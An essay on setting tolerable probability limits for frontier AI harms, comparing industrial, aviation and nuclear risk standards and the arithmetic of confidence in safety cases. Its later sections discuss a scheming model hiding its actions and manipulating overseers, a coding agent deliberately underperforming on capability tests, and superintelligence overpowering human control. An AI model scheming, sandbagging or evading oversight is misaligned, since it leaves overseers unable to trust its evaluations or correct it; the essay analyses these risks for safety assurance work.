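Suppose a developer shows that its model has a 1 in 1 million chance per year of causing an accident with 50 or more deaths. That probability is 200 times lower than the British limit and two and a half times higher than the Dutch one, so the developer and a critic could use chemical industry standards to reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for 1,000 or more deaths, which is a hundred times stricter than the British limit and a hundred times looser than the Dutch one.

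HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI system resembles a chemical plant even less than a dam or stadium does, because its users and victims can be anywhere, while the number of people living near a plant limits how many it can kill.

Limits on individual risk, by contrast, are too lenient for events that could kill everyone. If an event has a 1 in 1 million chance per year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is also 1 in 1 million, which is at the edge of the "broadly acceptable" region. Yet the average number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year, and humanity might end. Extending the lines for group risk to 8 billion deaths does not help either. The British line gives about 1 in 800 billion per year and the Dutch line about 1 in 6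 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and nobody could produce evidence that a risk is that low.

A regulator can still use the methods by which these industries chose their numbers. The aviation method sets a target that improves on a measured accident rate, so it could work for AI products that replace something with a known record, such as human driving. The nuclear method sets the limit at a small fraction of an existing risk, so a regulator could, for example, cap the losses one model may add at a small share of all cybercrime losses. Ziosi and colleagues mention a simpler rule, used by European transport regulators, that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. None of these methods gives a number for dangers that have no record or existing counterpart, such as losing control of a superintelligent system.

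### Levels proposed for AI

Several proposals for AI would require a probability limit but give no argument for a particular value. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues called for "affirmative safety", under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that they keep risks below thresholds set by regulators, who would still have to work out the values. They wanted the burden of proof to fall on the developer, as it does in nuclear power.

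In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley recommended thresholds for "intolerable" risks, including deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues note that other researchers see serious difficulties in expressing such harms in terms of risk management. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Berkeley recommendations, still found that thresholds across the field were largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They single out "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in thresholds for biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently.

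The few explicit figures researchers have published are mostly illustrations, including Clymer and colleagues' 0.1 percent and Buhl and colleagues' 1 in 10 million per year. The RobotCorp team did not derive its figure of 1 in 10,000 per quarter.

A much older limit on the probability of a global catastrophe came from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop the work if the chance was more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton had not consulted the people at risk, and wartime secrecy would have prevented it. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues called the probability that people lose control of advanced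 AI the "Compton constant". The constant is an estimate of the risk, so someone would still have to choose the limit.

Surveys could show how much risk the public would accept. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study in which Peng Liu and colleagues asked about 500 people in China what risk of death they would accept from self-driving cars. They concluded that people would want these cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The respondents could compare the risk with that of ordinary driving, which was familiar to them. In a survey about engineered pandemics, people would have to be asked whether they accept a chance of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Few people have any feeling for the difference, so their answers might depend mainly on the wording of the question.

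### A thousand deployments

If 1,000 independent deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unacceptable loss in a quarter, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 9.5 percent.

If 1,000 independent deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unacceptable loss in a quarter, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 33 percent. To keep the quarterly chance of any such loss across all 1,000 at 1 in 10,000, each deployment would need a limit of about 1 in 10 million.

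Deployments that share a model may not fail independently. In the extreme case, a shared flaw means that either all 1,000 fail or none do. The chance of any loss is then only 1 in 10,000 per quarter, but a loss would involve all 1,000 deployments. If each failure kills one person, the average is 0.1 deaths per quarter whether the deployments fail independently or together. If they fail together, the probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths is about 4 in 10,000 per year, which is 40 times the extended British line and 400,000 times the Dutch guide value. A regulator who assessed each deployment separately would miss this difference, because each one has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per quarter in both cases.

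Older industries mostly set limits for each site or aircraft and let the total risk grow with the industry. An airline industry that flies 80 million hours a year could have eight accidents a year from system failures and still meet the objective of one per 10 million hours. A 1981 proposal by the reactor builder General Atomics, included in NRC's history, was an exception. The company worked back from the expected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. It classed accidents with a frequency below 1 in 1 million per reactor-year as 99 percent certain never to happen over that lifetime, which implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years.

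Radiation protection shows how a regulator can divide a total limit among sources. International guidance limits a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources, and recommends a maximum of about 0.3 from any single source. A person exposed to three sources at that maximum would still be within the total limit. The American nuclear advisory committee supported a similar principle, that no single issue should account for more than about 10 percent of the risk a safety objective allows.

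For AI, the regulator would first have to choose what to divide the limit by:

- Equal shares for each system are simple, but a company could split one product into five and claim five shares. Everyone's share would also shrink whenever a new company entered the market.
- Shares in proportion to use would allow popular systems to operate, but would give most of the permitted risk to the largest companies.
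- If companies could use up the limit in order of arrival, early developers would leave nothing for later ones, even safer ones.
- An auction would give the shares to whoever could pay most, which is a poor guide to who would bring the public the most benefit.

A developer cannot make this choice for the whole industry, because it does not know its competitors' risks and has an interest in the result. A national regulator could make it for one country, but a model released elsewhere would add to the same total. Ziosi and colleagues list the accumulation of risk across companies as an open problem for developers, researchers, and standards and intergovernmental bodies. The regulator would probably need to reserve part of the limit for undeclared systems.

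### Benefits, consent and who bears the risk

The British limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Workers get wages and training and have at least some choice about the job, while the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society". In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from people's existing behaviour that they accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly, and found that they considered the current risk of most activities too high. The fact that people live with a risk is therefore weak evidence that they have accepted it.

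RobotCorp's top-level claim also doesn't specify how the risk is spread among people. If the company only just meets its target every quarter, it has about a 4 in 10,000 chance per year of causing unacceptable harm. Suppose that the harm is always one death. If 200 workers share the risk equally, each has a yearly risk of 2 in 1 million, which is close to the broadly acceptable level. If a single maintenance engineer bears all of it, her risk is 4 in 10,000. That is below the British limit for workers but four times the limit for the public, so the company may impose it on her if she works there but not if she is visiting.

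Some rules protect vulnerable people more strictly. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which must meet tighter risk limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The average risk can also be low while some people are unfairly exposed. In the late 1990s the British public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, to avoid paying for simple safety checks. AI can also endanger people who never chose the risk, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help.

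Benefits complicate the choice further. A hypothetical medical model might save 500 lives a year but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. On average, it would save 500 lives and cause 100 deaths a year. A regulator who only compared these totals would approve it. One who applied the British line for group risk would reject it, because the limit for 100,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million per year. The two regulators could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether benefits to patients can justify a risk to everyone else. More data about the model would not settle that disagreement.

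### The dispute over authority

Deciding what probability of harm is tolerable involves values as well as engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that risk thresholds need democratic deliberation and should not be set by AI developers. They say AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision because governments have not agreed on any thresholds. They also argue that these groups use the prospect of an arms race with China to justify lower standards, especially for military AI.

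Khlaaf and West rely on Starr, who separated the scientific part of risk analysis from questions of public values. He thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Starr also described two ways to value harm. One adds up days of disability across society, so one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. The other considers the harm to each individual, so the first case is worse. Khlaaf and West report his view that autocratic governments and armies give too much weight to totals for society, while democracies use a mixture of the two methods. An engineer who picks one method has made a political choice, perhaps without noticing.

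The history of the American nuclear goals partly supports them. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years. Even the expert committee that wrote the first numbers called setting them a mainly social and political task. But experts had more influence than "democratic deliberation" suggests, since the 0.1 percent figure in the 1982 draft was still there in 1986, after the comments and the trial.

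In 1981, while working at a research institute for the electricity industry, Starr proposed an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per person per year. (Both NRC and Khlaaf and West give this target as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, but 10<sup>−8</sup> is 0.01 per million.) Starr only proposed these limits, and the commissioners did not adopt them. A developer is in a similar position if it proposes a figure and invites a regulator to change it, but not if it decides alone whether its own model meets that figure.

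Khlaaf and West want AI in defence and safety-critical systems to meet established risk thresholds, which would stop developers from inventing lenient ones. This makes good sense where AI takes over an aircraft or reactor function that already has a risk limit. For a general-purpose model, someone would first have to choose between established thresholds, which can differ by a factor of 500 for an event that kills 50 people. If engineers made that choice, they would again be deciding how much risk the public should bear.

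The main reply to Khlaaf and West is that somebody has to set provisional limits, because companies are already releasing models and accepting some risk each time. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, although they consider regulators the most legitimate body to define them. HSE similarly warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

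A provisional figure risks becoming permanent if everyone builds their procedures around it. As a precaution, the American nuclear regulator could not use its goals to license plants during the two-year trial, and nobody could argue over them in its hearings. An AI regulator could publish a provisional limit with an expiry date and require developers to report their estimates against it, without yet approving or banning any model on that basis. Developers and critics would then learn how the figure worked before anyone depended on it.

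Expert bodies can draft the options and check the arithmetic, and some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues want panels that include members of the public. Elected politicians can also choose a number. British ministers did so for Canvey Island, where they had a particular place to consider, an estimate of its risk and a list of possible improvements. Legislators in California and New York have chosen how large a loss counts as catastrophic, but not what probability of such a loss is tolerable.

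## Why more critical systems need more precise claims

Where no legislator has set a tolerable probability, a developer can describe a loss as "unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 1 percent and another 10 percent. For a $1m loss, the expected loss would then be either $10,000 or $100,000, a gap of $90,000. For a $1bn loss, the gap is $90m.

A gap like this matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose a $50m safeguard would prevent the $1bn loss. If the probability is 10 percent, the safeguard saves $100m on average and is worth buying. If the probability is 1 percent, it saves only $10m and isn't. A company that misreads the word loses $40m on average by buying the safeguard needlessly, or $50m by wrongly going without it. With a $1m loss and a $50,000 safeguard, the same mistakes cost $40,000 and $50,000. An analyst might need two weeks to find out what the writer meant in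 either case, which is well worth it for the $1bn loss but hardly for the $1m one. If the safeguard for the $1bn loss cost $500m, it wouldn't be worth buying at either probability, and the company could leave the word vague.

Several vague terms in one claim make the problem worse, because their ranges multiply. A "major" loss might mean $1bn or $10bn, "unlikely" might mean a 1% or a 10% chance, and that chance might apply to one year or to the ten-year life of a product. The expected loss could then be anything from $1m to $1bn a year.

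### How engineering standards grade criticality

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of failure rates. A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high.

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure each time | Functions needed more often or continuously: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
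|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers work out the level from the harm. If the pressure in the tank rises dangerously about once in 20 years, and the owner will accept a burst at most once in 100,000 years, the valve may fail at most 1 in 5,000 times when it is needed, which puts it at level 3. This calculation needs a defined function, a defined failure and a number for each, so nobody could do it from a claim that the plant "poses no unacceptable risk".

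The ranges work best for hardware that fails at random. Software fails because of design mistakes, which have no natural rate, so IEC 61508 recommends stricter development methods at each higher level. At level 4 it highly recommends mathematical specification and proof, and an independent organisation has to assess the result. The developer follows the methods for a level and then claims the failure rate that goes with it. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect probabilistic assessment in their 2025 paper on confidence. Following the methods does not prove that the software achieves the rate, but it gives developers and reviewers a shared idea of how much work is enough, which frontier AI lacks.

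In aviation, more critical software needs more precise claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires both high-level and low-level requirements at its three most critical levels, but only high-level ones at the level below. A high-level requirement might be that the autopilot disconnects if its sensors disagree. The low-level requirements would specify which sensors, by how many degrees and for how long. Without the low-level requirements, a reviewer has to judge in one large step whether the code meets the high-level one, and will be less confident in the answer.

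The vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades each hazard in three ways:

- Severity runs from 1, for light or moderate injuries, to 3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and describes how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time scores 4.
- Controllability runs from 1 to 3. A hazard scores 3 if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm.

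Adding the three scores reproduces the standard's table of grades. A total of 10 gives grade D, the most demanding, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3, which gives grade D. A fault that makes the steering heavy during parking might score 1 + 4 + 1, a total of 6, and so need only ordinary quality management.

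The grade is assigned on the assumption that the fault has happened, regardless of how likely that is. It determines how much work the developer must do to show that the fault is rare.

### Grading Google DeepMind's safety case

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case applied the same three factors in April 2026, because DeepMind had not published a criticality analysis. *Lessons from External Review* gives their reasoning in an appendix.

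To assess severity, the reviewers considered what a misaligned Gemini could do inside Google. They assigned the highest severity class to worldwide disruption of Google's services, cyberattacks on national infrastructure, the disabling of safety mechanisms on other AI systems, and help with making biological weapons.

Exposure was harder to judge because DeepMind had not explained what "internal deployment" covered. It could mean all of Google, where the model might work on Search, Android and Chrome, which have billions of users, or only DeepMind, which builds frontier AI. The reviewers considered exposure substantial in both cases.

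They rated controllability as uncertain. A scheming model hides what it is doing, so people have less chance to step in. The staff who oversee it may also tire of false alarms, trust its work too readily or be manipulated by it.

The reviewers concluded that the case was highly critical. They wrote that a similar combination in a car or an aircraft would call for the most stringent assurance, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse and independent evidence, and independent assessment. DeepMind's published case did not meet that standard, which the reviewers attributed to the state of the field and not to DeepMind alone. They also found that without a risk target or a criticality grade, nobody could work out how good DeepMind's evidence needed to be.

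Their conclusion is convincing, but the car industry's scale fits AI only loosely. In ISO 26262, exposure measures how often a dangerous situation arises, while the reviewers mainly considered how many people and systems Gemini could reach. The severity scale also stops at a single death, so a failed brake and an attack on a national power grid get the same score. The reviewers did not assign a letter. Scores of 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability would give a D, but lowering exposure to 2 would give a B. The grade could therefore have changed by two steps depending on how the reviewers interpreted "internal deployment", which was not defined.

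The grade reflects how dangerous misalignment would be, so it stays the same even if Gemini is probably not misaligned. Similarly, a reliable steering column does not make locked steering less dangerous.

### When doubt about the argument exceeds the risk in the claim

A high grade usually leads to a very small probability in the claim, but a general formula shows how easily doubt about the argument can outweigh it. Let *p* be the probability of harm in the claim, *c* the confidence that the argument for it is sound, and *q* the probability of harm if the argument fails. Then

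total risk = (1 − *c*)*q* + *cp*.

Suppose a claim puts the risk of harm at 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in the argument for it. If harm is certain whenever the argument fails (*q* = 1), the total risk is about 5 percent, five hundred times the claimed figure. If *q* is 1 percent, the total risk is about 6 in 10,000.

The formula also shows where further work would help. Starting from the second of those cases, a developer could improve any one of the three inputs:

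| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None (*c* = 95%, *p* = 1 in 10,000, *q* = 1%) | 6 in 10,000 |
| Cut *p* to 1 in 1 million | 5 in 10,000 |
| Raise *c* to 99% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Cut *q* to 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

The most helpful changes are to strengthen the argument or to add a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong, such as RobotCorp's physical limits on its robots. Barrett and colleagues (August 2026) worry that a coding agent might deliberately do badly on capability tests, which would make every statement about its abilities unreliable. Limits on a robot's speed and force work the same way however capable the agent is.

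Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg developed this reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had an extremely small chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his colleagues replied that if an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, but arguments of that type are wrong one time in a thousand, that figure is a poor guide to the actual risk. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out or somebody miscalculated. In 1954, a mistake of theory led American physicists to expect the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

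Safety engineers reached a similar result. In 2011 Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and three colleagues examined a common way of being cautious. An expert who is 99 percent confident that a device fails less than once in 100,000 uses might claim only that it fails less than once in 1,000, and treat this weaker claim as certain. But in the worst case, the remaining 1 percent of doubt means that the device fails every time. The chance of failure is then

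0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1 in 100,

which is ten times the supposedly cautious figure. To justify 1 in 1,000, the expert would need slightly more than 99.9 percent confidence, or a good reason to think that the device works most of the time even if the original claim is wrong.

### What high confidence requires of each part

If harm is certain whenever the argument fails, 99.99 percent confidence in a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 would bring the total risk down to about 2 in 10,000. Even 95 percent confidence is hard to reach, as the seven-part fragment in the 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues shows.

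The fragment's conclusion is that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims support this conclusion: the developer detects the attack within one day, updates the safety case within five more days, and takes the model offline within one more day. Each claim has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, which is a statement that the evidence supports the claim. A fourth side-claim states that the three claims together are enough for the conclusion. The conclusion needs all seven of these parts, three pieces of evidence and four side-claims.

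The product method multiplies the confidence in the parts. If each part has confidence *x*, then

*x*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *x* = 0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.9927.

The sum-of-doubts method, which shares the 5 percent of doubt among the seven parts, gives *x* = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929. Both results are about 99.3 percent, so a reviewer can be wrong about each part only about once in 140 times. The two methods differ more when confidence is lower. When the team tried illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 percent for the three pieces of evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims, the product method gave 20 percent. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

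For overall confidence of 99.99 percent, the seven doubts can add up to only 1 in 10,000, which leaves about 1 in 70,000 for each part. Larger cases are harder still:

| Overall confidence | Doubt allowed per part, 7 parts | Doubt allowed per part, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 1 million |

It is hard to see how anyone could know that their doubt about a claim such as "we would detect any new attack within a day" was 1 in 70,000 rather than 1 in 700.

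The calculation assumes that the argument is logically sound, that no parts are missing, and that the conclusion depends on every part. It also assigns equal doubt to each part, although a reviewer might be almost certain of one and unsure of another. The product method further assumes that the parts are independent, which the sum-of-doubts method does not. The parts here are probably related, because the same team and budget may be behind all three claims. If the seven parts were either all true or all false, a doubt of 0.7 percent in each would leave the conclusion at 99.3 percent, so the 95 percent is the pessimistic end of a range.

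Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their position on when confidences in claims can be multiplied. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), allowed this only if the claims were independent. In 2024 they argued that the product is also valid for dependent claims in a sound case, because a reviewer judges each part on the assumption that the rest of the argument holds.

In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby say they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both methods ignore the structure of the argument, which is why more thorough cases score lower. They had already warned that the absolute numbers meant little and were mainly useful for comparing arguments. The 99.3 percent requirement therefore illustrates well how doubts accumulate, but it is not a suitable target for developers.

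*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes doubt in more detail than a single figure can, by separating belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Two reviewers may both be 50 percent confident, one because the evidence is strong on both sides and the other because there is no evidence. This method records the first as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second as (0, 0, 1). In the paper's worked example, the conclusion remained partly uncertain even with full confidence in every input, because the reasoning connecting the claims was uncertain.

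More elaborate calculations are not necessarily more trustworthy. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve earlier proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, including some that separated disbelief from uncertainty. They got implausible results from all twelve by slightly changing the proposers' own examples.

### Independent lines of argument

A developer can reach high confidence more easily with two separate arguments, each sufficient to support the conclusion, because the conclusion is unsupported only if both fail. If they fail independently and each has a doubt of 1 in 100, the combined doubt is 1 in 10,000. If each argument has seven parts, each part may have a doubt of 1 in 700, compared with 1 in 70,000 if a single seven-part argument had to reach the same confidence alone.

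DeepMind's case had this structure, since DeepMind only had to show that Gemini lacked either stealth or situational awareness. If each argument had a doubt of 10 percent and the two were independent, the combined doubt would be 1 percent. But both rely on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If there is a 5 percent chance that this premise is false, the total doubt is about 6 percent, and adding a third similar argument would not bring it below 5 percent. Both arguments also rely on behavioural tests, so a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would undermine both. The reviewers thought a model with only one of the abilities could still cause severe harm, so they recommended that DeepMind show Gemini lacked both.

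Bloomfield and Rushby explain with a formula why diverse evidence is worth more than repeated evidence. If *C* is the claim, *E*<sub>1</sub> the existing evidence and *E*<sub>2</sub> the new evidence, then

*P*(*C* | *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>) / *P*(*C* | *E*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *C*, *E*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *E*<sub>1</sub>).

New evidence supports a claim most when that evidence would be unlikely if the claim were false. After a set of tests, a reviewer might be 80 percent confident that some software has no critical fault. Another set of similar tests would find nothing 98 percent of the time if the software has no such fault and 93 percent of the time if it has one. If those tests find nothing, her confidence rises only to about 81 percent. A different method, such as mathematical analysis of the code, might find nothing 95 percent of the time if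 there is no critical fault but only 20 percent of the time if there is one. If she uses that method instead and it finds nothing, her confidence rises from 80 to 95 percent.

### When the most critical systems are the least understood

A serious objection to asking for more precision as the stakes rise is that the most critical systems are often new and poorly understood, so a precise claim about them can go well beyond the evidence. "A probability below 1 in 10,000" sounds carefully measured even if someone chose the number without measuring anything.

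In their August 2026 study, Barrett and colleagues drew up registers of what a decision-maker would not understand. In one, they graded the decision-maker's grasp of how RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 figure was derived as "Not at all", and recorded that the decision depended on it. Under their rules, the decision-maker must then find the derivation, rely on someone who demonstrably understands it, or not make the decision. This is a sensible safeguard because it stops people from treating a clearly worded target as a finding.

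The objection is much stronger against precise numbers than against precise terms. A developer who knows little about a system can still state which configuration, loss and period she means, and then show her uncertainty by giving a probability range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If the loss is $1bn, a regulator might reject the system because that range is so wide. Rejecting it would be much harder to justify if the developer had only called the loss "unlikely".

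Bloomfield and Rushby argue that justified confidence in a critical system requires "near-complete understanding" of how it works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. Some doubts may remain, but the developers must show that the risk from each is below a threshold. Small doubts can also add up, so ten of one type may be acceptable even if a hundred are not.

Understanding a system also makes up for testing that nobody could carry out. If nothing else is known about it, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failing. If engineers already have good reason to be 95 percent confident that the system has no critical faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without a critical failure likely. Regulators can then approve a new aircraft because they are confident it will be safe for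 its first few months of service, and use the record from those months to support confidence in the next period.

This answer applies to conventional systems such as flight controls, whose developers chose the design and can explain it. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with AI elsewhere. Nobody comes close to fully understanding a large neural network, so applied strictly, their standard would rule out relying on a network's good behaviour for any critical function. DeepMind's reviewers came close to this position in writing that behavioural tests of a black box cannot on their own provide enough assurance for a highly critical deployment. A developer can still place a poorly understood model inside a system of well-understood controls, as RobotCorp plans to do, and make most of its precise claims about the controls.

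The August 2026 study examined how far this approach extends. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations according to what people can observe and test:

| System | Main evidence | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and is fully testable | Measurements of the system | The answer itself |
| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests within limits, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
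| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| Has no precedent | Analogies and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning |

They place RobotCorp in the third row and use *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the fourth. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction, and call for a treaty to stop anyone from building one. The team divides the argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human control, and the first lethal failure would be final.

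The team found evidence for these claims, but much of it concerned theories and analogies, since the system does not exist. They suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious doubts. A safety case would fail if such doubts remained, but an argument for danger needs far less confidence. If someone gives each of the four claims a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent. Hardly anyone would then call the book's argument proven, but a 6 percent chance of extinction is far higher than any limit that safety regulators have used.

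The study describes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aviation, including tested theories, several layers of defence and organisations that learn from failures. The safety case for a highly critical system may become so large that no single person understands all of it. People also tend not to adjust their judgement to the size of a harm, so a head of government might react to a million deaths much as they would to a billion. The team thinks decision-makers may need new tests for this bias, but has not developed any.

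Barrett and colleagues recommend designing decisions so that people learn more before they commit, for example through gradual deployment. RobotCorp could let the agent write code for one robot in a fenced area before it works on the rest. With superintelligence, gradual deployment helps only while failures remain survivable. The book's fourth claim is that the first lethal failure would not be survivable.
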